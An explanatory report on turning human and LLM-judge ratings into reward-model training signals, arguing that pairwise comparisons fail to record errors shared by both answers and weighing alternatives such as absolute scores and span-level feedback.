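# Pairwise comparisons and their alternatives for catching subtle errors in AI answers

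## How judgments of answers become a training signal

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting, one short piece at a time, what should come next. Training on a huge body of existing text makes it fluent and knowledgeable, but does not make it good at answering questions. Developers therefore train it further on judgments of its answers. The usual judgment is a pairwise comparison, in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt (a question or an instruction) and picks the better one. The rater can be a person or a language model, which is then called an LLM judge.

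If both answers in a pairwise comparison contain the same mistake, the rater's choice doesn't record it. Raters could instead score each answer separately, rate its accuracy apart from its style, or mark the wrong words. Whether any of these methods would help depends partly on what raters notice and partly on how developers use the judgments.

### From a judgment to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from a model that can already follow instructions and has three steps:

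1. Raters judge answers that the model has written.
2. Developers fit a reward model to those judgments. This is a second model, usually the language model itself with a small extra layer on top, which takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number for how good the answer is.
3. The language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

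A reward model is needed because people don't have time to grade everything a system does in training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train simulated robots and Atari players from human opinion. Such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could grade, so they showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and fitted a reward model to the answers. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, they trained a simulated robot to do backflips.

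Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same recipe to GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose language model at the time. They had example answers to imitate for about 13,000 prompts. For 33,000 prompts, the 40 contractors they hired ranked several model answers from best to worst (a ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons). The final reinforcement-learning step used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising a given text, the resulting InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A pipeline built on comparisons can therefore reduce factual errors, but it is harder to tell how much of this reduction came from the comparisons, because the figure covers the whole pipeline, including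 the example answers.

No person reads or judges answers in the third step. What the raters noticed can affect the language model only through the reward model's score, which depends only on what the reward model learned from the recorded judgments and what it retains from its earlier training.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, treats RLHF as now only one of several components of this later training. Another component trains models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known solution. A program usually can't check a few paragraphs of history, so someone still has to judge them. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the language model directly on the pairs without a separate reward model, so it still depends on the same comparisons.

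### The Bradley-Terry model

Comparisons arrive as wins and losses, while the reward model has to output numbers. The bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A and B are two answers to the same prompt, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are their scores from the reward model, and $P$ is the probability that a rater picks A. The logistic function σ, in which $e$ ≈ 2.718, turns any number $z$ into a probability between 0 and 1. Here $z$ is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead for A gives 0.73, and a three-point lead gives 0.95. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

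Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the raters' actual choices probable. For each pair, developers compute a penalty

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The reward model scores both answers, and the logistic function turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the rater prefers A. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the rater's actual choice, and training adjusts the reward model to lower the average penalty. Suppose the rater chose A. If the reward model scored A one point above B, the penalty is 0.31; if it scored A one point below B, the penalty is 1.31. The strength of the correction is one minus the probability given to the rater's choice, so 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. A choice that the reward model already predicted therefore changes it little. Lambert points out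 that adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, because only their difference enters the formula.

Christiano and colleagues partly allowed for rater error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, reasoning that people slip at some constant rate even when the right choice is obvious. This covers lapses of attention that are equally likely to favor either answer, but not a kind of mistake that most raters usually overlook, because missing it biases the judgments in one direction.

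The training data for this formula are pairs of answers, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Lambert warns that the chosen answer was clearer, safer or less wrong than the one the rater saw next to it, but is often not correct in any absolute sense. He adds that models can still learn from pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong, provided the labels are good.

### Why comparisons became the default

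Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them. They also tested how this choice affected training by replacing the comparisons with each clip's true numerical reward. For the simulated robots, fitting to comparisons worked much better than fitting to the numbers, probably because the size of the rewards varied widely. In the Atari games, the two approaches gave different results, but neither was consistently better.

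Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested the two ways of asking more directly in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, with 100 people per task. Each person either gave a number for every item or saw the items in pairs and picked the larger. The researchers then turned the numbers into orderings and counted how often each group got a pair the wrong way round (for two tasks with no right answer, they counted disagreements instead). The people who compared did better in all seven tasks, and finished faster. The gap was wide for distances between cities (17% wrong when comparing, 46% when scoring) but very small for ratings of advertising taglines (29% against 31%).

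One of the seven tasks is close to this report's subject. Participants either counted the misspelled words in paragraphs of text or said which of two paragraphs had more. Those who compared got 40% of pairs wrong and those who counted got 46% wrong, while guessing would get 50% wrong. Comparing was more accurate, but neither group was much good at finding errors in running text.

The other standard argument is that a comparison needs no agreed scale. One person's 5 out of 7 is another's 4, and Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, note that one person's scale can even shift from day to day. They cite a well-known set of image-quality ratings collected in seven sessions, each limited to a single type of distortion. The scales did not match across sessions, and the makers of the set needed eight further experiments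 to align them. Comparisons avoid this problem, and people can make them without training.

These are good reasons, but only for thinking that comparisons put things in the right order. The error rates that Shah and colleagues give for the seven tasks concern only the order within each pair, so they would not reveal whether a format that orders answers well had lost information about how good each answer is.

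### Five formats for a judgment

In the simplest format, the rater says whether A or B is better. In many interfaces, raters also say by how much. Lambert describes an eight-point scale from early RLHF work at the AI company Anthropic, running from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with no neutral middle. The developers reduced each rating to a win or loss before fitting the reward model, so the extra detail was not used in training.

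A second format adds two buttons to the comparison. A tie button lets the rater declare the answers equally good. Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous models, has one. A both-bad button lets the rater declare that neither answer is acceptable. A tie records only that the rater judged the answers equal, whether both are excellent or both are terrible, while "both bad" records that each answer fell short of some standard.

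An absolute score rates one answer on a fixed scale, without comparing it to another. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale of 1 to 7, but a scale can also have just two values, such as pass and fail or thumbs up and thumbs down. The scale needs an anchor, a fixed reference point such as the line between pass and fail. Without one, scores drift, as the image-quality ratings did. The wording of the scale also matters a lot. In Lambert's example of a five-point scale, a 5 means "correct, clear, and notably helpful", which combines accuracy and style in one number.

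In per-attribute rating, raters judge each quality separately, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. An ordinary reward model has to compress many qualities into one number, including honesty, tone, format, length and taste, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of his course. Separate ratings keep at least some of these qualities distinct when the rater judges them.

The most detailed format is span-level feedback, in which the rater marks the exact words, sentence or step that is faulty, often with an error type and a severity. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) argues for this format because people struggle to compare two answers overall when each contains a different mix of faults, while marking and classifying the faults shows which part of an answer has which problem. In mathematics, the natural span is a step of the working, which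 the rater labels correct, neutral or incorrect. These marks make it possible to use a fine-grained reward, which scores each part of an answer or each type of error separately instead of giving one number for the whole answer.

Even when raters give more detailed judgments than pairwise comparisons, the model may not be trained on that detail. Lambert describes a common method that converts absolute scores into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. The model is then trained on the pair.

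### Two answers about penicillin

Suppose a user asks for a short history of penicillin and the model writes two answers. Both say that Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1938, but the right year is 1928. Answer B also places his laboratory in Oxford, when it was at St Mary's Hospital in London. The date is Answer A's only error, and Answer A is better organised.

The wrong date is a shared error because both answers make it, while the wrong city is a one-sided error because only B makes it. Which label applies depends on which answers are compared. If A were compared with a third answer that correctly gives 1928, the wrong date would be a one-sided error.

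Both mistakes are also subtle errors, meaning mistakes that a reader can easily miss because the answer is otherwise fluent and plausible. The date is wrong by one digit. Oxford is part of penicillin's history, since Howard Florey and Ernst Chain turned it into a usable drug there, starting in the late 1930s, which also makes the false year sound plausible.

The table shows what an ideal rater who notices everything would record in each format. The scores are invented and use a scale of 1 to 7.

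| Format | What the rater enters | Trace of the wrong date (shared) | Trace of the wrong city (only in B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A is better | None | Contributes to B's loss, with no reason given |
| Comparison with tie and both-bad options | "Both bad", or "A is better" if the rater finds A acceptable | Some, if the rater presses "both bad" | None under "both bad"; otherwise as in a plain comparison |
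| Absolute score | A: 4, B: 3 | Lowers both scores, with no reason given | Lowers B's score, with no reason given |
| Per-attribute rating | Accuracy: A 3, B 2. Organisation: A 6, B 4 | Lowers both accuracy ratings | Lowers B's accuracy rating |
| Span-level feedback | "1938" marked in A and B, "Oxford" marked in B, each as a factual error | Exact location in both answers | Exact location in B |

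Moving down the rows can lose information as well as add it. Pressing "both bad" records that something is wrong with A but not that A is the better answer, at least where the interface accepts only one button. The span marks locate both mistakes but don't record A's better organisation, unless the rater can also mark good or bad structure.

Real raters miss some mistakes. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that as the company's models improve, their mistakes become more subtle, which makes them harder for its paid raters to spot and makes comparing answers much harder. One of its examples is a short function that ChatGPT wrote to keep users inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checks only that a file's path begins with those characters, so it also lets through a folder with a similar name. The code looks fine at a glance, and a rater who takes it to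 be fine will enter no complaint in any of the five formats, just as a rater who does not know when Fleming made his discovery will leave "1938" unmarked. A different format can directly recover a mistake that a rater saw but had nowhere to record. It helps with a mistake the rater never saw only if it makes people read differently, for instance by sending them through the answer sentence by sentence.

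## Why a comparison does not record an error that both answers share

Suppose the rater of the two penicillin answers notices that both give the wrong year, 1938. The rater picks answer A because it is better in other ways, and would also have picked it if both dates had been right.

### The argument step by step

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The chance that a rater picks A depends only on how much better A is than B. This is the assumption behind the Bradley-Terry formula.
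2. An error that appears in both answers, and counts equally against both, lowers their quality by the same amount.
3. The gap between the answers therefore stays the same, and so does the chance of each label.

Suppose A would score 2.0 and B 1.2 if the date were right. The gap is 0.8 and σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69, so raters pick A 69% of the time. If the wrong date lowers both scores by three points, A falls to −1.0 and B to −1.8, but the gap is still 0.8 and raters still pick A 69% of the time. More votes on this pair would not reveal the error, because a thousand raters would cast about 690 votes for A in either case.

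An error that both answers share also goes unrecorded when developers fit the reward model, because the penalty depends only on the gap between the two scores. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) prove that, under certain conditions and with enough comparisons, such a reward model approaches the true reward only up to a constant that the data do not determine.

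Both premises can fail. The second fails if the wrong year is a passing detail in A, while B reasons from it and explains that Fleming made his discovery just before the war. The error then lowers B's quality more than A's, and the comparison records the difference between the two reductions, but still not the part they share. As for the first premise, Sun and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that every answer has a fixed quality, that each rater sees it with some personal bias, and that these biases vary as much for bad answers as for good ones. Raters who lose patience with two bad answers would break the last assumption. Their choices would drift towards 50–50, and the reward model would treat the answers as close in quality, but not necessarily as poor.

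A third answer shows what the comparison loses. Let C be Answer A with the date corrected, so that it is worth the full 2.0. C should beat A, now at −1.0, 95% of the time. But a reward model that ignores dates and scores A at 2.0, B at 1.2 and C at 2.0 fits the comparison of A with B just as well as the true values do. This model rates A and C as equal, and the label for A and B cannot correct this.

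### How often both answers have the error

Let $p$ be the chance that an answer contains a given kind of error, and let $\rho$ (rho) be the correlation between the two answers in a pair. It is 0 if an error in one answer tells you nothing about the other, and 1 if the two always have the error together or lack it together. Then

$$P(\text{both have it}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p), \qquad P(\text{only one has it}) = 2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$$

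The $p^2$ is the chance of two independent errors, and the term after it is what the correlation adds. With an error in 30% of answers, the pairs divide as follows:

| Correlation ρ | Only one answer has the error | Both have it | Neither has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 9% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 19.5% | 59.5% |
| 0.8 | 8.4% | 25.8% | 65.8% |

The error is equally common in all three rows, but a rater has a fifth as many chances to vote against it in the last row as in the first. If a rater always picks the answer without the error when there is one, 9% of the chosen answers contain the error at ρ = 0, compared with 30% if the rater picks at random. At ρ = 0.8, 25.8% of the chosen answers contain it, so even perfect choices remove very little of the error.

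Why would two answers from the same model be correlated at all? A model draws each answer separately, with some randomness in the choice of words, so for any one prompt the draws are independent. The correlation appears because some prompts are much harder than others. If $q$ is the chance of an error on a particular prompt, and $p$ is the average of $q$ over all prompts, then

$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance of } q}{p(1-p)}$$

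A model has ρ = 0 if it errs 30% of the time on every prompt, and ρ = 1 if it always errs on 30% of prompts and never on the rest. When ρ = 1, a pair of answers to the same prompt never has an error in only one of them. Real models fall somewhere in between. Statisticians call ρ the intraclass correlation, and researchers can measure it by giving a model the same questions several times.

### How strongly errors correlate

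Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, whose automatic judge passed or failed each program. For the 14 models with consistent settings, the correlation between two runs ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. That puts the typical model close to the bottom row of the table, but the runs used a low temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is), and a higher one would probably lower the correlation. Two programs can also fail the same problem because of different bugs, which would be two one-sided errors, so the share of pairs in which both programs fail is only an upper limit on the share in which both contain the same bug.

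*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports somewhat lower values for models that search the web and use other tools. Most of the models answered each question 64 times. The correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.71 on questions that require facts from several documents, and from 0.30 to 0.77 on a test of practical assistant tasks. The 0.30 came from GPT-4o on the hardest of these tasks, where it succeeded only 6.6% of the time. GPT-5's correlation on the same tasks was 0.63. The researchers counted runs that timed out as wrong answers, which adds randomness that has little to do with what the model knows.

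Unlike those two teams, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) checked in *Too Consistent to Detect* whether a model's wrong answers were the same. Whenever a model got a trivia or science question wrong, they drew 15 more answers and called the error self-consistent only if all 15 meant the same as the first. They tested nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. So the larger the model, the greater the proportion of its errors that any two samples would have in common. The models date from 2024 and the questions have short answers, so this is better evidence for the direction of the trend than for its size in current systems.

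Developers can also pair answers from different models, which should make more of the errors appear in only one answer. The available figures measure different things, so the size of the increase is hard to estimate. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random picks among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

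Part of this agreement exists because almost every model is prone to choosing certain wrong options. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) adjusted for this by estimating how likely the other models in their set of 38 were to choose each wrong answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the remaining excess agreement averaged 0.17 for the pairs of models whose writing was most alike and 0.09 for the least alike, using a similarity measure based on how well their texts compress together. These results are useful for choosing which models to pair, but the uncorrected figure matters more here because a rater sees the same mistake in both answers whatever caused it.

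The results for free-text answers are more hopeful than those for multiple choice. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which one Qwen model repeated the same error in every sample, and found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of them. This is compatible with the 60% figure because Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and that offered three wrong options, while the Llama model could also be right, vary its answer or make a different mistake.

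### Learning from pairs where only one answer is wrong

The best reply to this argument is that it is correct but doesn't matter much, because the same reward model scores every answer to every prompt. If the model is trained on enough pairs in which an answer with an invented quotation loses, it can learn to deduct points for invented quotations. It will then deduct points from any answer that contains one, even when both answers in a pair do.

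In fact a reward model couldn't work in any other way. Sun and colleagues contrast it with Arena, where 130 models played more than 26,000 matches each on average. An answer in a reward model's training data typically appears in one comparison, which is far too few to estimate a separate score for it. The reward model has to score answers by their features. In the simplest version, which goes back to the 1970s, the score is a weighted sum of features, and the formula for a comparison becomes

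$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (f_A - f_B)\big)$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ list the features of each answer and $w$ holds their weights. If both answers have an invented quotation, that feature cancels in the subtraction and the pair has no effect on its weight. The weight comes from the one-sided pairs, and then applies to all answers. In the table's last row, 10,000 pairs still contain 840 one-sided cases. For a common type of error, that may well be enough.

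Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, provide some evidence for this reply. They used direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini first labeled every answer in a set of preference pairs as factual or not. Ordinary training on the preferences raised the rate of false answers in five of seven models. The researchers then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels wherever the chosen answer was false and the rejected one was true. Without any change to the training formula, this lowered the rate in all five models tested. Pairs in which only one answer is false can therefore teach accuracy in the ordinary pairwise format, provided the true answer is labeled as chosen.

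Their full method also requires a wider margin between the two answers when only the rejected one is false. It raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 50.0% to 58.5% on the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while ordinary training lowered it to 47.2%. The TruthfulQA result deserves more weight than the rates of false answers, because TruthfulQA has its own answer key, whereas GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and judged those rates. The TruthfulQA questions also came from outside the training set, so at least some of what the model learned carried over.

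Even this method can't use its factuality labels when both answers are false. The extra margin is proportional to the difference between the two labels, which is then zero, so the pair counts as an ordinary preference. Both answers were false in about 10,000 of the 45,000 training pairs, though this is not a natural rate because the researchers had rebalanced the data. When they left those pairs out, the rate of false answers rose in three of the five models and fell in two. A model may still learn something from other differences between two false answers, but these results are too mixed to show whether it does.

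The reply therefore holds only if raters correctly label enough one-sided cases, which assumes that they notice the error when only one answer has it. The error must also belong to a type that the reward model can recognise in new answers. Invented quotations, sums that don't add up and claims that contradict the source text each have features in common with other errors of their type.

An isolated fact is harder to learn from comparisons on other topics. A reward model can't learn that Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 from pairs about invented quotations, however many it sees. It can learn at most a general preference for true statements, which helps with the date only if it already learned the right year in earlier training. If developers build it from a language model that writes 1938 nearly every time, the reward model may well lack the right year too.

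Tan and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained small networks to detect wrong answers from a language model's internal state, then tested them on a separate set of questions. Given one wrong and one right answer, a detector gave the wrong one the higher error score 86% to 92% of the time when the model's error varied between samples. When the model repeated the error in every sample, the detectors succeeded only 69% to 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The detectors generalised to new questions, but they were worst at the errors most likely to appear in both answers of a pair. Adding a second detector that read the answer through a different language model raised the range for repeated errors to 79% to 88%, which suggests that a reward model built from a different model would miss fewer of them. However, these detectors learned from right-or-wrong labels, and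 a reward model trained on comparisons could do better or worse.

When a model has a systematic misconception, a pair of its answers rarely contains the error in only one of them. If each answer to a prompt independently has probability $q$ of containing the error, the share of such pairs is $2q(1-q)$, which is 50% when the model errs half the time but only about 2% when it errs 99% of the time. If the model gives the same outdated dose in every answer that mentions a drug, other prompts about that drug won't produce such pairs either.

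Developers can deliberately look for pairs in which only one answer has the error. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a procedure that takes many answers to a prompt and keeps the two with the widest gap in factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are verified as true. The gap must exceed 0.1. The two lengths must also be within about 10% of each other, because the more factual answer tends to be shorter and the model would otherwise learn to be brief. The procedure produced 3,700 pairs. It needs an absolute score for each answer to choose a pair, and when every answer to a prompt has the same error, it cannot find a pair in which only one answer has that error.

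Another possibility is to compare answers to different prompts. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to stay within one prompt, and show that under fairly general assumptions the answers in a cross-prompt pair differ more in quality, so raters label more pairs correctly. If the penicillin answer with the wrong date were paired with a sound answer about photosynthesis, only one of the two would contain an error. But the rater would then have to decide whether a history of penicillin is better than an explanation of photosynthesis, which is an odder question than which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

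### When an equal deduction makes no difference

A second reply is that, once the reward model is finished, the language model learns from differences in score between answers to the same prompt. If every one of those answers should score three points lower, the reward model's failure to subtract the three points does no harm.

As far as the mathematics goes, this is right. In RLHF, developers usually maximize the average reward minus a charge for moving away from the starting model. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, give the known solution to that problem:

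$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability after ideal training, $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty keeps the model close to the starting model, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Subtracting 3 from the reward of every answer multiplies every term by $e^{-3/\beta}$. $Z(x)$ shrinks by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change.

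Sun and colleagues go further and argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. That is enough for a system that writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The formula above also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so only the constant shift is harmless there.

But the deduction has to apply to every answer the model might write, and a pair contains only two of them. Suppose both samples shown to raters say 1938, but during reinforcement learning the model writes the correct date, 1928, once in twenty tries. Those correct answers, like Answer C in the earlier example, deserve three points more than the others. A reward model that never learned to penalize the wrong date gives them nothing extra, so training does not favor them. The second reply therefore works only where the model never writes the correct version, and in that case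 better scores would not have helped either.

### When every sample has the error

Suppose a model writes eight histories of penicillin, and all eight date its discovery to 1938 instead of 1928. An expert scores each one separately and deducts three points for the error. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms subtract the group's average score before adjusting the model, which cancels the deduction. Marking "1938" as a factual error doesn't change this, since all eight answers get the same mark. Without the subtraction, the low scores would make all eight answers less likely, but they wouldn't provide the correct year, so the model might switch to 1935.

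As training rewards, absolute scores and span-level feedback work better than a comparison when some samples are right and others wrong, because the comparison might draw two wrong ones. But when all the samples share the same error, no scoring method gives a reason to prefer one over another, and a correct answer has to come from outside those samples.

Sampling more widely may produce an answer without the error. If the model makes the error 90% of the time on this prompt, all of eight samples will contain it 43% of the time, but all of 64 samples will contain it only 0.1% of the time. At an error rate of 99%, all 64 samples will still contain it 53% of the time. Sampling from several models helps more when their errors differ. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of multiple-choice questions, while the best single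 model got 90.5% right. Some of those correct answers will have been lucky guesses. The developers also still need someone who can tell which answer is right, because a majority vote of the 15 models scored only 84.3%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they tended to outvote the models that got it right.

A person can also supply the answer, either by correcting "1938" to "1928" or by writing a demonstration from scratch, like the example answers that Ouyang and colleagues used. Pairing the corrected answer with the original ensures that only one of them has the wrong date. People make mistakes too, but their mistakes may be more varied than models' mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among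 human forecasters. These figures may not carry over to the history of penicillin, which is a very different task from forecasting.

Absolute labels are still useful, most simply for filtering, even where they provide no training signal for reinforcement learning. Suppose developers want a model to imitate the better answer from each pair. If they select answers by comparison alone, they will include Answer A despite its wrong date, which a pass-or-fail accuracy check would catch.

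A related use is deciding when a system should say that it doesn't know instead of answering. That takes a cut-off below which no answer is good enough. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues that scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model can't easily support one, because they express only relative preference, and proposes labeling some training answers as good, normal or bad to tie the scores to a fixed scale. Adding these labels changed average accuracy on four reward-model benchmarks by less than one point for each of four model sizes. This fits the section's argument that the absolute level of a score hardly matters for ranking answers but is useful for decisions that need a cut-off.

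Finally, developers can use absolute labels to find the prompts that need corrected answers. If every sample for a prompt fails an accuracy check, a few more samples from the same model are unlikely to help, and an expert's time is probably better spent writing a correct answer than ranking the failed samples.

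## Seeing two answers at once and judging one against the other

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers together and says which one is better. Developers can choose these two features separately. The loss described so far comes only from asking which answer is better, since a rater who sees both penicillin answers could still score each one or mark its mistakes.

### Display and verdict

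*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999), a review of research on how people value things, distinguishes "evaluation mode" from "evaluation scale". The mode is joint when people see several options together and separate when they see one option alone. The scale is the kind of response people give, such as a choice, a rating or a price. For rating AI answers, this report uses the plainer words "display" for the mode and "verdict" for the scale.

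| Display | Absolute verdict on each answer | Relative verdict on the pair |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | Scoring an answer from 1 to 7; pass or fail; marking the errors in a single translation | Reading A, then reading B, then choosing |
| Both answers together | Scoring both answers from 1 to 7; marking the errors in two translations side by side | The usual pairwise comparison, including one that asks how much better A is; votes on Arena |

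Arguments about comparisons and scores usually contrast scoring one answer seen alone with choosing between two seen together, which changes both the display and the verdict. In the tests by Shah and colleagues, for example, the people who compared items may have had a lower error rate because they saw two items together, because they only had to order them, or for both reasons.

The rows differ by degree. Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate display as the ends of a continuum, because someone who judges options in sequence may remember the earlier ones. A rater who scores eight answers to the same prompt one after another is somewhere in the middle.

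### Features that both options share

The previous section's argument applies even if a rater fully penalizes both answers for the wrong date. Psychologists have found that people choosing between options may not fully penalize a flaw that the options share.

*Cancellation and Focus* (Houston and Sherman, 1995) models choice as feature matching. A person starts from one option, compares its features with the other's, cancels the shared ones and gives extra weight to those unique to the starting option. In the first experiment, people chose between the items in a series of pairs, then evaluated both the chosen and the rejected items. Some pairs shared bad features and differed in their good ones, while others shared good features and differed in their bad ones. Items from the pairs with shared bad features got higher evaluations, as one would expect if people had disregarded the shared features.

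This is a worry for absolute scores too, because the evaluations came after the choice. If raters of AI answers behave the same way, someone who picks the better penicillin answer and then scores both might deduct too little for the wrong date they share, even after noticing it. Dhar and Sherman (1996), in *The Effect of Common and Unique Features in Consumer Choice*, argue that the same process can make a whole set of options more or less attractive, so the rater might also too readily judge the pair acceptable.

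In Houston and Sherman's second experiment, some people saw the two items side by side and others saw them one after the other. The advantage for pairs with shared bad features was the same in both groups. Cancellation therefore seems to come more from asking people for a preference than from how the items are displayed, although a direct test would also need people who saw both items and were never asked to choose.

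The display did change how people treated unique features. When they saw the items in sequence, their preference depended on which item they took as the starting point, and the side-by-side display removed this effect. Hodges reports in *Reasons for the Referent* that in earlier studies, the second option's unique features had a disproportionate influence. A one-sided error, such as the wrong city in Answer B, could therefore count against B more if the rater reads B last. The effect was smaller when Hodges asked students to list reasons about two student-government candidates, or two college courses, before rating them. Requiring a written reason might therefore help where raters can't see both answers at once.

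### What a second option makes easier to judge

Seeing two options together also has an advantage. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) demonstrated this with two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the bigger dictionary, while students who saw only one tended to offer more for the intact one. All the students were asked how much they would pay, so the only difference was whether they saw one dictionary or both.

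Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Students who see only one dictionary therefore rely on the condition of the cover, while those who see two can also compare the number of entries.

A further experiment tested this explanation with CD players. Player J had lower sound distortion (0.003% against 0.01%) and Player S held more discs (20 against 5). Students who saw both offered $228 for J and $204 for S on average. Those who saw only one offered $212 for J and $256 for S. When Hsee told other students that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%, the reversal disappeared, and they preferred J whether they saw one player or both. So the second player had helped mainly by showing students what counts as a good distortion figure,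 and a stated range could do the same.

Hsee and colleagues tested how knowing the range of scores affects ratings. They asked 294 students to rate an applicant's potential from 0 to 10 based on a score from an unfamiliar exam. With no other information, students gave an average rating of 5.1 for a score of 1,100 and 5.8 for a score of 1,400. When they knew that the worst score was 1,100 and the best was 1,400, the ratings were 3.0 and 8.3. Ratings on an absolute scale can therefore hide a difference that becomes clear once raters know the range of what they are rating.

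For AI answers, the hypothesis predicts different results for the two kinds of error. Suppose a rater doesn't know when Fleming discovered penicillin and sees a single answer that says 1938. Like 0.01% distortion, the date is a number the rater can't call good or bad, so the score will depend on things that are easy to judge, such as clear writing. If a second answer says 1928, the rater can see that at least one date is wrong and look it up. If both answers say 1938, the rater has no contrast to notice, and the agreement might even be reassuring.

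Obvious flaws can also count for more when people judge an option alone. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw one set of dinnerware at a time valued a set of 24 intact pieces above a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. When they saw both, they preferred the larger set, which contained everything in the smaller one. Similarly, a rater could score an untidy but accurate answer too low when seeing it alone.

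These are predictions by analogy. The participants were mostly students imagining purchases, and the experimenters told them each option's good and bad features, including flaws such as a torn cover. A rater who checks facts has to find a flaw before weighing it, and none of these experiments measured how well people find flaws.

These studies show that how options are shown and what kind of judgment people make have separate effects. Hsee changed people's preferences by changing only whether they saw the options together or separately. Hsee and colleagues also describe an experiment by Nowlis and Simonson in which everyone saw the same products together, but some people chose one while others rated how likely they were to buy each. The choosers favored cheap products, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave oven, and the raters favored expensive ones, such as a $179 Panasonic.

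### Translators who saw one translation or two

The best test of side-by-side display on real errors comes from machine translation. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge 377 segments of news translated from Chinese to English and 104 from English to German. A segment is one or more sentences, and the translators could see the surrounding text. They worked under three protocols:

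- In single marking, they saw one translation and marked each error with a category and a severity. This is the standard form of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme that turns such marks into a score.
- In side-by-side marking, they did the same with two translations of the same text in view.
- In side-by-side ranking, they saw two translations and said which was better or much better, or that the two were about the same, without marking anything.

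The second protocol differs from the first only in its display, and from the third only in the kind of verdict translators give. For each language pair, the researchers chose five pairs of translation systems of similar quality, because small differences are hard to judge in practice. The same three translators judged a given translation under all three protocols.

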